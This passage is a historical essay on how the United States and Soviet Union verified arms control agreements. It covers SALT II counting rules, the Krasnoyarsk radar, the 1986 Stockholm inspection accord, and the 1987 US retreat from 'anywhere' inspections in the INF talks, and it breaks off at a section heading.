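The two governments argued for years about how to verify MIRVed missiles, which carry several warheads. One early idea, which Perry took from press reports of 1975, was for the Soviet Union to display special handling equipment beside the silos where it was installing MIRVed SS-18s. The equipment could confirm the MIRVed missiles Moscow wanted to declare, but its absence at other silos would not have proved that the missiles there carried single warheads. An American paper from November 1975, *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975), still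 listed the verification of MIRVed missiles as unresolved.

In SALT II the Soviet Union accepted the American solution, which officials summed up as "once MIRVed, all MIRVed". If either side had tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if some carried only one. Every launcher of a type tested with such a missile counted as a launcher of MIRVed missiles. All SS-19 silos therefore came under the ceilings of 1,200 launchers for all MIRVed missiles and 820 for land-based ones. A separate article barred both sides from testing or deploying an existing type of ICBM with more re-entry vehicles than it had already carried, which for the SS-19 was six.

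Together, these rules roughly limited the number of warheads, which nobody could see. The Soviet Union could keep 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each, or 3,080 warheads. If it filled the other 512 places with SS-19s, with six warheads each, it would add 3,072, for a total of 6,152 warheads on its MIRVed ICBMs. The true limit was higher, because the treaty also allowed one new type of light ICBM with up to ten warheads.

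The overcounting affected Soviet missiles as well as the Minuteman III. By Lowenthal's figures, the SS-18 force in 1982 had 58 missiles with one warhead, 225 with eight and 25 with ten, for a total of 2,108 warheads. At ten apiece, the same missiles would count as 3,080 warheads, so the Soviet Union got no credit for deploying versions with fewer.

Milburn and Watman thought that satellites could also reveal any secret substitution of MIRVed missiles, because their silos looked clearly different and needed different command posts. The treaty text suggests that the negotiators were less sure. It counted all ICBM launchers around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two missile areas in Ukraine, as launchers for MIRVed missiles, without distinguishing between silos. The negotiators also required any launcher built or converted in the future to show from the outside which kind of missile it was for, which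 would hardly have been necessary if the difference were always visible.

### Limiting what the cameras could see

Harris thought negotiators were tempted to limit whatever they could verify, even when other things mattered more to the strategic balance. SALT I fits this, since it froze the number of launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. A silo that had held a single-warhead missile could later hold one with six warheads and still count as one launcher.

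Verification was only part of the reason SALT I did not ban MIRVs. In 1969 the American team considered a ban on testing MIRVed missiles, enforced by forbidding either side to release several objects in space. But American reconnaissance satellites did this too. CORONA and GAMBIT each dropped two film capsules, and HEXAGON would drop four. The NRO tried to write a rule that would ban the missile tests but allow the satellites, using the objects' weight and drag and the time and place of release, but could not find one that worked. On-site inspection, which officials had discussed in 1968, might have helped, but Perry doubted that the United States would have let Soviet inspectors examine its warheads silo by silo.

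But the United States also wanted MIRVed missiles for itself. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) reports that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon in May 1969 that a ban on them would leave the United States with fewer warheads to answer a Soviet first strike. Being able to verify the ban would not have removed that objection.

SALT I's vague limits on missile size caused a different problem. The American delegation had stated on its own how much larger a replacement missile could be, but the Soviet Union had not accepted that limit. The Soviet Union then replaced its SS-11s with the larger SS-19. The change was easy to see by satellite, but it was not clear that it broke any rule. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Senate that the Soviet missiles violated an American interpretation of an American statement, and that he did not know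 what binding force this had. SALT II set more precise limits. It barred both sides from enlarging a silo's internal volume by more than 32 per cent, and it made the SS-19 the dividing line between light and heavy missiles.

### Missiles in storage and on the road

Better cameras could not solve the problem of stored missiles. SALT II barred both sides from keeping more than one ICBM per launcher at launch sites and from developing equipment to reload silos quickly. The United States could look for missile transporters and loading equipment around a silo field, but it was much less likely to find a missile in an ordinary, distant warehouse.

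Milburn and Watman were confident about most of the treaty, but they conceded, as a cautious assumption, that the Soviet Union might secretly deploy 100 ICBMs of an existing type. These missiles would be only about 4 per cent of the 2,250 launchers allowed, but with ten warheads each they would add 1,000 warheads to a Soviet missile force that had about 7,500 in 1982.

Mobile missiles posed problems of both storage and search. Even mobile anti-missile launchers, a smaller worry, would have strained the satellites. The NRO calculated that looking for them would mean photographing every built-up area in the Soviet Union twice every six months. This was the main reason its most demanding plan raised the number of HEXAGON launches from four a year to six, at an extra cost of $96 million. Two photographs in six months might reveal a launcher that stayed in one place, but not where a moving one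 had gone.

Some weapons were hard to verify even when satellites could see them. Perry wrote that lengthening the fuselage of a cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft with a warhead, by 15 or 20 centimetres could double its range from about 650 miles to 1,300. SALT II dealt with this much as it dealt with the SS-19. If either side had flown a cruise missile more than 600 kilometres, every missile of that type counted as long-range. But a state could gain confidence in a cruise missile without flying it to its full range, so tests might not reveal how far it could fly.

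In at least one case, Moscow had to rely on an American promise that Soviet satellites could not check. The United States pledged in the treaty documents to keep the Minuteman III to no more than three re-entry vehicles, although it had tested the missile with seven.

### Coded telemetry and the lost stations in Iran

By the late 1970s the Soviet Union was encrypting some of its telemetry. American stations could still record the signal but not necessarily understand it. American negotiators had considered a ban on suppressing telemetry as early as 1969, but Article XII of the ABM Treaty mentioned deliberate concealment only in general terms.

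Under a compromise in SALT II, each side could encrypt its telemetry except when doing so impeded verification of the treaty. This made some sense, because missiles also transmit data unrelated to any treaty limit, and neither military wanted to give that away. But the two sides had no agreed list of which readings verification required. The side encrypting its telemetry had to judge what the other needed to know, and the other could complain to the Standing Consultative Commission.

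Complaining about encrypted telemetry was awkward for American officials. To show that a coded channel was hiding the SS-18's throw-weight, they would have had to explain which readings they needed and why their other sources were not enough, and Soviet engineers could have learned a good deal from that. Lowenthal reported frequent accusations that the Soviet Union had used encryption to impede verification, and denials by American officials that it had succeeded. Both the accusation and the denial could have been true of a particular test, since radar might have supplied data missing from the telemetry. START later required both sides to broadcast telemetry openly.

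The Iranian revolution of 1979 took away a different part of the evidence, the early flight of missiles launched from Tyuratam. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides the first part of a flight from a distant station. The posts in Iran were close enough to follow the missiles as they rose. The United States lost these posts just as the Carter administration was preparing to defend SALT II in the Senate.

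Milburn and Watman argued that critics were confusing military intelligence, which aimed to learn everything about a Soviet missile, with verification, which required only the facts that bore on a treaty limit, often with less precision. Their argument was fair for warheads, which the bus released late in the flight, within view of the sensors around the Pacific. It is less convincing for throw-weight because measuring it, as Lowenthal explained, required monitoring the flight more completely, from launch to re-entry. Verifying the 5 per cent rule for new missiles therefore depended more on the lost stations than counting warheads did. Satellites and the stations in Turkey could fill some of the gap.

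The revolution also showed how much "national" technical means could depend on other countries. The Soviet Union had promised not to interfere with American monitoring, but an agreement with Moscow could not guarantee continued access to a listening post in Iran.

In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off considering the treaty, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, and it never came into force. Two years later Lowenthal presumed that both sides were tacitly observing the rule on encryption, though the disagreement over what the rule required continued.

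### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Satellites did find one serious violation, of the ABM Treaty. Under the treaty and a 1974 protocol, each country could defend only one place against missiles. Defending a whole country would require a network of very large radars to track incoming warheads, and these take years to build. The treaty therefore restricted radars as well as interceptors. A new early-warning radar had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, where it could give warning but was badly placed to guide a defence of the interior.

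In July 1983 the United States began questioning the Soviet Union about a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

*National Security Decision Directive 313*, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, sets out the American answer in its instructions for a 1988 review of the treaty. The Krasnoyarsk radar's antenna pointed towards the horizon, which suits a radar watching for missiles rather than satellites. Few satellites would cross its field of view at useful heights, and other Soviet radars could track them better. The radar also filled a large gap in the Soviet missile-warning network. This evidence was persuasive, but the radar's purpose still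 had to be inferred. The same instructions told the delegation to reject a Soviet proposal to classify radars by their physical features, because the features seen by national technical means would give only ambiguous results.

The case against the radar was strong because the treaty restricted where such a radar could stand and which way it could face, instead of relying on its purpose. A photograph could show the radar's location and direction, though it could not prove what Soviet generals wanted it for.

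Finding the radar did not make the Soviet Union remove it. After five years of complaints, construction had slowed but the buildings were still there. The United States wanted them demolished and their foundations blown up, and told its delegates to reject any deal that traded this for concessions on American radars in Greenland and England. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, conceded in October 1989 that the radar violated the treaty.

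The discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar is good evidence that satellites could find a huge structure that took years to build in the open, but weak evidence that they would have found a few dozen hidden missiles. Harris quotes a colleague who observed that analysts had, by definition, never found anything the Soviet Union had succeeded in hiding, and that finding so much else might have made them smug.

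### Why satellites could not police a ban on the SS-20

The SS-20 was mobile, had an unknown number of spares, and was closely related to an ICBM, the three-stage SS-16. Milburn and Watman described the SS-20 as the SS-16's first two stages, carried on an identical launcher. Critics of SALT II feared that the Soviet Union would stockpile third stages and add them to its SS-20s, which could then reach the United States.

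The Soviet Union agreed in SALT II not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, and specifically not to produce its third stage. A separate protocol, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, would have banned the deployment of mobile ICBM launchers and test flights from them until the end of 1981. The United States had a good chance of detecting a test but no reliable way of knowing whether a factory was making third stages. Milburn and Watman reasonably relied on the missile's test record, rather than on monitoring of production, to judge the risk negligible. By their account, the SS-16's last tests had all failed, and no cautious military would depend on it.

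None of this limited the SS-20, whose range was too short for SALT II to cover. A ban is easier to verify than a ceiling, especially for a weapon that moves. If an analyst saw a launcher on Monday and another on Thursday, a ceiling would require deciding whether they were the same one, while either sighting would show a violation of a ban. Perry thought that a total ban on mobile ICBMs might be credible when a numerical limit was not. But he warned that a carefully disguised deployment of missiles small enough for ordinary roads and railways might escape notice.

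Satellites could have shown Soviet crews destroying launchers and closing the known SS-20 bases, but not how many missiles the factory had made, so the United States would not have known how many were missing. The Soviet Union could have kept some missiles without digging silos or, since the SS-20 had already been tested, starting a new series of test flights. American monitoring was best at detecting those two activities. The Soviet Union might have wanted an occasional launch to check that old missiles still worked, but it could have put that off for years.

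To be confident in a ban, the United States would have needed a Soviet count of the missiles and some way to check that count at the places where the missiles were made and stored. In 1977, the year the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, Perry wrote that Washington might find some form of close inspection indispensable in the next round of agreements.

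## How Moscow came to accept inspectors

Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, after the West German parliament voted to accept the American missiles NATO was deploying in response to the SS-20. The only East–West arms talks still running that winter were new ones in Stockholm, about the risk of surprise attack in Europe. In August 1986, the Soviet Union agreed at Stockholm to let foreign inspectors examine its troops on Soviet soil and gave up the right to turn them away. Less than eight months later, it offered the United States more extensive missile inspections than Washington was willing to accept.

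### Gorbachev's first year

When Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, he wanted better relations with the West but had no concrete plan, according to *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta, 2021), a study of how Moscow came to accept the Stockholm inspections. Andrei Gromyko, who had opposed Baruch's plan in 1946, was still foreign minister, and Soviet policy changed little.

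That July, Gorbachev replaced Gromyko with Eduard Shevardnadze, the party leader of Georgia, who had no diplomatic experience. Hotta found that Shevardnadze relied more on his colleagues' views and gave negotiators abroad more freedom. One of those negotiators was Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation in Stockholm.

Gorbachev also weakened the generals' hold on arms control advice, as the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence described in a secret assessment, *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987). In July 1985 he reportedly told senior commanders in Minsk that the party ran the military. He later gave civilian advisers a larger role and set up an arms control unit in the party's Central Committee. Until then, the armed forces had held a near monopoly on the expertise needed to judge inspection proposals, so a political leader who doubted their objections had almost nobody else to ask.

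### The January 1986 programme

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev publicly proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. In the first stage, the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their long-range weapons and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, according to a summary by the National Security Archive (2016), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. Britain, France and China would join from 1990, and a final stage starting in 1995 would eliminate the remaining weapons.

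The General Staff, which planned Soviet military operations, wrote the programme, not Gorbachev's reformist advisers. Its chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, had begun work on the plan in the spring of 1985 with a few officers and the diplomat Georgy Kornienko. Savranskaya and Blanton report in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the drafters thought the United States would almost certainly refuse. If it did accept, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in tanks and troops. Gorbachev's spokesman Andrei Grachev later wrote that by adopting the plan Gorbachev "trapped" the generals into supporting deep cuts. Grachev was a loyal aide writing long afterwards, but the generals would have found it awkward to oppose a programme they had written.

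In his statement, Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection to check that states had destroyed or limited their weapons. This was less new than it sounded, because Moscow had told the United Nations in 1959 that inspection could grow in step with disarmament. Western governments therefore had reason to wait for details. Hotta found that in the following months Gorbachev announced new initiatives while Soviet negotiators continued much as before. On 28 May, Gorbachev told a closed meeting of diplomats that they must learn "quickly and seriously" to turn ideas into concrete action, according to the published text, *У переломной черты* (1986) ("At the Turning Point").

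### American seismographs near Semipalatinsk

In the same month the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismographs around each country's main nuclear test site. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in the summer of 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same, but American officials doubted that anyone could verify a ban. In July 1986 American seismologists began recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, and two more stations followed.

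Seismic signals weaken as they travel, and the rapid vibrations fade first, so a nearby station can detect explosions that a distant one would miss because of background noise. The experts had disagreed over this problem in 1959. With no Soviet tests to record, the Americans measured earthquakes, background noise and how well the local rock carried signals. They could then estimate how small an explosion a network of nearby stations might detect.

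When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch off the instruments at their stations during the explosions. The stations could still help show whether a test ban was verifiable, but the Americans could not use them to measure new Soviet weapons. This was a sensible way to limit what else the Americans could learn, though a working test ban would have needed instruments that stayed on.

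### The concession in Stockholm

The Stockholm conference had opened in January 1984 with 35 countries, including the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, a history based on Western archives, shows that the two alliances were far apart. NATO wanted governments to announce their military exercises in advance, invite observers and accept inspections. The Soviet side preferred general pledges, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and looser terms that would not commit it to strict verification.

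The KGB and the General Staff opposed admitting inspectors. Hotta credits Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Grinevsky with overcoming this opposition. Grinevsky was well placed to judge what the Western delegations would accept, and under Shevardnadze he had the freedom to explore it, but only Gorbachev had the authority to overrule both institutions. Hotta describes a "quiet war" between the Foreign Ministry and the General Staff that made Soviet decisions complicated and improvised. The historian Vladislav Zubok writes in a Boston Review essay that political leaders used military and party discipline to break the resistance, and that Akhromeyev was among those who had resisted.

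At the same time, the generals were unhappy about the halt to nuclear testing. The Spectator (1986) noted that Akhromeyev had referred in August to unnamed "critics" who feared that a longer halt would damage Soviet security. Gorbachev defended the halt on television on 18 August. Eleven days later Akhromeyev went to Stockholm and announced that the Soviet Union would accept inspections. Sending Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, probably reassured Western governments, and it made the decision harder for other officers to disown.

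An argument about aircraft nearly prevented an agreement. By 2 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986), the Soviet delegation was insisting that inspectors fly in planes supplied and piloted by the host country. NATO feared that a host might supply defective planes to obstruct an inspection, and suggested neutral ones. The Soviet demand also had a practical basis, since a foreign aircraft could carry hidden sensors. The delegates eventually left the choice of aircraft to the two states involved, provided that the inspectors had a continuous view of the ground.

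### What the Stockholm agreement allowed

From January 1987 each state had to give at least 42 days' notice of any exercise involving 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. If 17,000 troops took part, it normally had to invite observers from all the other states. Inspections were for cases where one government doubted that another was keeping these rules. Article 65, which Lundin quotes in a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, gave each state "the right to conduct inspections on the territory of any other participating State".

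A state that received an inspection request had to reply within 24 hours and let the team in within 36. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to survey an area from the ground, the air or both. No state had to accept more than one inspection a year from the same country, or more than three in total, which was also the most Khrushchev had offered for a nuclear test ban.

The inspectors had no right to enter military installations, ships, vehicles or aircraft, or other places normally closed to outsiders. A team of four could not open a hangar or look inside a missile canister, but it could still find out whether a division had left its barracks, because an unannounced exercise involves thousands of men moving across open country.

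The observation posts that Khrushchev suggested in 1963 would have been similarly limited, so the larger change was to the right to refuse an inspection. Soviet negotiators had kept that right in the test ban talks of the late 1970s, but the Stockholm rules removed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* called this the first time the Soviet Union had accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside the country.

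The agreement was politically binding but not a treaty, and it did not reduce anyone's forces. Moscow was admitting inspectors without first getting disarmament in return, which reversed the order it had defended since 1946. Soviet officers disliked on-site inspection, and Lundin writes that the military establishments of several countries strongly resisted it.

### From Reykjavik to the offer to Shultz

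Gorbachev met President Ronald Reagan at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986 and told him he would accept whatever verification was needed to remove American doubts. He also agreed to leave British and French weapons out of the count and accepted deep cuts in Soviet missiles in Asia. But he offered all this as a package that required Reagan to keep his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence, within the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

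Savranskaya and Blanton explain that the Soviet Defence Ministry had accepted the concessions on intermediate-range missiles only as part of this package. A separate INF treaty therefore required Gorbachev to abandon terms his military had relied on. By early 1987 he was less afraid of SDI, partly because Soviet physicists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev doubted it could work.

Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued for separating the issues in a memorandum of 25 February 1987, which the National Security Archive (2019) summarises. His main reasons concerned American politics. Scandal had weakened Reagan, the Republican right was strong, and little time remained before the next election. If Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range weapons while Reagan was in office, he needed an INF treaty soon. Moscow was also about to resume nuclear testing, and a new initiative would limit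 the damage to its image in Europe. The Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body, agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February.

The talks then turned to verification. Savranskaya and Blanton give two accounts of who proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" that March. In one passage they call it a Soviet proposal that went beyond the American position, and in another an American proposal that Moscow surprised Washington by accepting. The second account fits better with the draft treaty the United States had put forward earlier that month. When Secretary of State George Shultz raised the subject in Moscow on 14 April, Gorbachev offered him a more comprehensive inspection regime than the United States was ready for. In August, Washington withdrew its own demand for inspections anywhere.

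At the same meeting Gorbachev agreed to give up the SS-23, a new missile that Russians called the Oka, although the Soviet Union had tested it to only 400 kilometres and the treaty's lower limit was to be 500. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze avoided objections from the generals by leaving them out of the discussion. Akhromeyev, who normally attended such meetings, arrived only after the talk of shorter-range missiles had ended, and nobody told him what Gorbachev had conceded. Defence Minister Sergei Sokolov later called the decision a "state crime".

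Sokolov lost his post at the end of May, after Mathias Rust, a young West German, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside the Kremlin. Gorbachev replaced him with General Dmitry Yazov, who owed Gorbachev his promotion. The purge weakened opposition to the treaty, but it came too late to explain either the Stockholm concession or the April offer.

### Why the answer changed

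The change of leader best fits the timing. Moscow had refused automatic inspections under Brezhnev and his two short-lived successors, and it accepted them 17 months after Gorbachev took over. Zubok puts most weight on "new thinking", Gorbachev's belief that in the nuclear age no country could make itself safe by making others less secure. A leader who believed this had less reason to treat every foreign visitor as a spy. But his beliefs alone do not explain why the concession came in August 1986 and not a year earlier. Hotta's account of the new minister, the freer negotiator and the struggle with the General Staff explains much of that timing.

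Economic strain gave Gorbachev a motive to seek agreements. The CIA estimated that Soviet growth fell from an average of 4.0 per cent a year in 1966–75 to 2.2 per cent in 1981–84. On 14 August 1986, two weeks before the Stockholm concession, Gorbachev complained that oil was harder to extract, its price was falling and the country was going into debt, according to his aides' notes of Politburo meetings (Chernyaev, Veber and Medvedev 2008, *В Политбюро ЦК КПСС…*, "In the Politburo"). Before Reykjavik, according to Zubok, he warned the leadership that in another arms race "we will lose it, because we are at the limit of our capabilities".

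This is good evidence that Gorbachev wanted to limit military spending, but the economy had been slowing since the mid-1970s without making Brezhnev more willing to admit inspectors. The CIA also thought that earlier investment had probably given Soviet factories enough capacity to produce most of the weapons the military expected through 1989. Zubok dates serious budget pressure to the end of 1988, after the INF inspections had begun. Admitting inspectors to watch an exercise saved no money either. The economic strain made agreements with the West more valuable to Gorbachev, and to get them he had to accept inspection, among other things.

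Western governments had made inspections a condition of agreement. NATO had asked for them in Stockholm from the start, and Kosaka credits Britain and West Germany with helping to arrange the final compromise. The American Pershing II missiles in West Germany added pressure because they could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Gorbachev described them as "a gun pressed to our temple", and the INF Treaty would remove them. But when they first arrived, in late 1983, the Soviet Union left the talks. Anatoly Dobrynin, its ambassador in Washington, wrote in his memoirs that Reagan's belligerence had the opposite of its intended effect. Pressure was therefore at most part of the cause, since the same missiles had contributed to a walkout under an earlier leader before contributing to a treaty under Gorbachev.

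The case that scientists influenced Soviet policy is strongest on nuclear testing. Velikhov led the Soviet side of the seismic project and also advised Gorbachev. Zubok quotes the historian Matthew Evangelista, who credits the international disarmament movement with the idea for the Soviet testing halt and above all with its long duration. The American seismologists arrived seven weeks before Akhromeyev's announcement, so Soviet leaders had already seen that foreigners with instruments could work near a secret site without an obvious disaster. This may have made inspectors easier to accept, but Hotta's explanation of the Stockholm decision centres on diplomats and political leaders. A few seismologists under escort were also much less threatening to the army than inspectors who could arrive at 36 hours' notice.

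Historians disagree about how much the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 26 April 1986 changed Soviet policy. Zubok believes that it forced Gorbachev to act and destroyed the old attitude to secrecy. Shevardnadze later said that it "tore the blindfold from our eyes". Hotta concludes that it was not the decisive reason for the Stockholm agreement. Moscow accepted inspectors four months after the accident, which is consistent with either view. But Hotta studied this decision and traced it to a dispute between ministries, while Zubok was explaining Gorbachev's overall attitude to nuclear weapons. Chernobyl could have made Gorbachev more determined to disarm without being the main reason he accepted inspectors at military exercises.

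Gorbachev may also have accepted inspectors because he came to believe that secrecy hid incompetence more often than strength. Khrushchev had kept inspectors out partly to conceal how few missiles he had. If secrecy now mainly protected officials from criticism, the country would lose less by admitting foreigners. On 3 July 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo that officials had silenced a scientist who questioned building reactors in crowded areas, and that when Chernobyl exploded nothing was ready, not even enough radiation meters (*Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session*, 1986). Three weeks later he complained that the military had dug itself in at Vladivostok, which made it hard to open the port to foreigners. These remarks show that he was impatient with secrecy while Moscow was coming to accept inspectors. But they concern reactors and a closed city, so it is a guess that the same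 impatience led him to accept military inspections.

### What the minutes and memoirs leave out

The published Politburo notes contain almost nothing about the Stockholm decision. Between 24 July and the end of September 1986 they record discussions of housing, foreign trade and the coming summit, but no debate about inspectors. The only reference to the conference is on 29 September, when Gorbachev told his aides that others were turning towards the Soviet Union "in the UN and in Stockholm". Chernyaev and colleagues warn that the notes are not a stenographic record and do not cover every item on the agenda, so there may have been a debate that they omit. The more vivid accounts of the argument come from participants' memoirs.

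Better records can also mislead. In the notes of the 26 February 1987 meeting, every speaker supports a separate INF treaty, including Sokolov, who later attacked the concessions. The National Security Archive's editors think the leaders had probably settled the matter privately before the meeting. On 16 April Gorbachev told the Politburo that his talk with Shultz had been "good but empty" and did not mention giving up the Oka missile. He formally told them about that concession in July.

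The memoirs are least reliable where their writers were defending themselves. Shevardnadze wrote that Akhromeyev had sat beside Gorbachev during the negotiations on the Oka and must have known who agreed to give it up. The transcripts of 13 and 14 April show that Akhromeyev was absent from those discussions. Officers complained for years that Gorbachev had surrendered a missile whose range was too short for the treaty to cover. But a paper prepared for a meeting of senior officials on 16 October 1987, less than two months before the signing, put the true range of a modified Oka at up to 600 kilometres and advised against telling the Americans. Savranskaya and Blanton found the paper in the files of a Central Committee official.

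The General Staff's archives remain closed. In *堀田主君学位請求論文審査報告*, their examiners' report on Hotta's later doctoral thesis, Hosoya, Ogushi and Itabashi (2025) praised the research but found that it did not make clear how power was divided between the Foreign Ministry, the Defence Ministry and the KGB. Hotta also attributes the coup attempt of August 1991 partly to the military's suppressed anger over Stockholm. This is plausible, but the army acquired many larger grievances in the five years between Stockholm and the coup attempt.

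Without the General Staff's papers, historians cannot tell whether Gorbachev persuaded Akhromeyev to accept inspectors or ordered him to. They also cannot tell how Soviet officers estimated what foreign teams would learn, which sites they most wanted to protect, or how much they expected to gain from inspecting NATO in return.

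## How Washington withdrew its demand to inspect anywhere

On 12 March 1987, a month before Gorbachev made his offer to Shultz, American negotiators in Geneva asked for the right to inspect any site where they suspected the Soviet Union of hiding missiles. Inspectors would come at short notice, and the host could not turn them away. In August the United States dropped the demand, mainly because its own intelligence agencies and allies did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right.

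The draft treaty of early March would have let each side keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles outside Europe, which for the Soviet Union meant 33 SS-20s. To verify this limit, the United States proposed inspecting any site in either country that could hold such missiles or launchers, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's official history, *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (Staples, 1988).

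Other parts of the package were demanding. Each side would permanently station about 200 people at six to 14 missile facilities in the other's country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*. Both would stop encoding telemetry. American officials said the Soviet Union was then encoding more than 90 per cent of its own.

### Dating the demand

Accounts differ on when the United States first asked to inspect suspected sites. The August 1987 Los Angeles Times article *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* says the Reagan administration had "long demanded" such inspections, while the National Security Archive dates the proposal to March 1987.

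The American demand to inspect suspected sites in the INF talks dates from March 1987. In November 1983 American officials were considering inspections only at declared places, such as assembly plants, launcher garrisons and storage sites, according to *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, a study by Baker, Hart and Doherty for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. The American proposal of February 1986 mentioned "on-site inspection/monitoring" but not suspected sites. At Reykjavik that October, the two sides agreed in principle to inspect the destruction of missiles, the missiles that remained and the facilities connected with them. Staples first lists suspected sites in the American proposal of 12 March 1987.

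The United States had proposed inspecting suspected sites earlier, in other negotiations. President Lyndon Johnson's 1964 proposal to freeze missile numbers included a quota of visits to such sites, and an American paper of February 1983 on banning chemical weapons would have allowed inspections wherever suspicious activity occurred. The August newspaper report was therefore fair about arms control in general but misleading about the INF negotiations.

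### What Soviet inspectors could have asked to see

An administration official told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet Union could in principle demand to visit CIA headquarters, but that the United States would then demand to visit the KGB's. The official expected "mutual restraint" because the Soviet Union had more to lose from such an exchange. That restraint might have protected an office building that nobody could seriously suspect of holding a missile, but it would have given less protection to an aerospace factory or a weapons laboratory with large sheds, where Soviet officials could plausibly have claimed to suspect one.

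Many of the factories belonged to private companies. Senator Dale Bumpers said Congress would have to pass a new law before Soviet inspectors could enter them, though Pentagon officials doubted it. The American proposal covered only facilities that the two governments owned or operated. The Soviet draft treaty of 27 April covered private plants as well as those the government owned or had under contract. Soviet negotiators then asked for access to American bases in every foreign country, and to any site, whoever owned it, in the parts of Western Europe where the United States deployed its missiles. The Soviet terms would have opened many more private firms and allied bases to inspection.

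Moscow had not accepted the American text outright, however. Its April draft left out inspections of suspected sites, even though Gorbachev had offered Shultz very extensive verification two weeks earlier. Staples complains that Soviet negotiators could not explain key parts of their position while claiming in public to be more demanding than the Americans. Staples, writing an American official history, had reason to stress this, but the gap between Gorbachev's offer and the Soviet draft was real. Washington knew that Moscow wanted a great deal of access, but not exactly what terms it would sign.

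### What the Pentagon had already studied

In their 1983 study, Baker and colleagues considered what Soviet inspectors might learn at American bases in West Germany that held the Pershing Ia, an older missile than the Pershing II. In the most intrusive case, a Soviet team could account for every missile in a battalion by visiting its barracks, missile garrison, alert site and training areas.

At the garrison, the inspectors would learn how many missiles and launchers were under repair. They would have trouble learning much else about the battalion's readiness, because the battalion would stop normal work during the visit. They would not see the secret technology inside the warheads and guidance systems. Soviet agents could already watch the alert sites from public paths along the fence. Baker and colleagues thought the inspections would only marginally affect the missiles' readiness over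 a year.

They worried more about cameras and recorders, since an inspector might photograph things unrelated to the treaty. They suggested using simple devices, giving the host a copy of every photograph, or having a neutral country such as Austria or Switzerland supply the equipment.

The risks at missile bases therefore looked manageable. But Baker and colleagues wrote that an ideal system would also let inspectors into any other facility that could store a missile. They doubted that American officials would allow Soviet inspectors to do this. They expected resistance over secret technologies and operations, domestic law, and the concerns of allies, and all three came up in 1987.

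A missile base is also a poor guide to what an inspector might learn at a listening station or a nuclear weapons laboratory. The most sensitive equipment at a base is inside the missile, but a visitor to a listening station could see the size and direction of an antenna, which may show which signals it collects.

### The August withdrawal

By early August 1987, Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, had told reporters that the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories was dividing the intelligence agencies and worrying some allies. Officials were then considering inspections at two hours' notice and six resident teams of 100 people in each country, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987). Carlucci said some of the agencies wanted exemptions and that it was too early to judge whether the inspections would be too intrusive.

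Reagan approved the change later that month. The CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency (which intercepts foreign communications) and the Department of Energy (which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories) had demanded a ban on these inspections wherever Soviet visitors might see sensitive intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany objected to inspections of suspected American missile sites near their own sensitive bases. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this opposition was the main reason for the change.

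If Washington had exempted only its sensitive sites, the Soviet Union would have wanted the same right and could have hidden missiles at the sites it exempted. A list of American exemptions would also have shown Soviet intelligence where to look for secrets.

The second official reason was that in July Gorbachev had agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide. The Soviet Union would have to destroy their assembly and maintenance facilities too, which would make a secret force harder to keep. American officials had told Soviet negotiators in April that giving up the last 100 warheads would make verification simpler, so they did not invent this argument to excuse the withdrawal.

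In August, though, the argument was incomplete because the two sides had not yet agreed to a total ban on production and test flights. Staples says the ban became possible only when they agreed to destroy the missiles in three years instead of five. Carlucci had also pointed to evidence that the Soviet Union was making the SS-25, an ICBM that the treaty would still allow, in the same plant as the SS-20. The United States nevertheless dropped its demand for permanent inspectors at missile plants. In October, Soviet negotiators disclosed that the first stages of the SS-20 and SS-25 looked alike from the outside. They then proposed that American inspectors monitor the exits of the plant at Votkinsk, and the United States accepted.

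### Did Washington expect a refusal?

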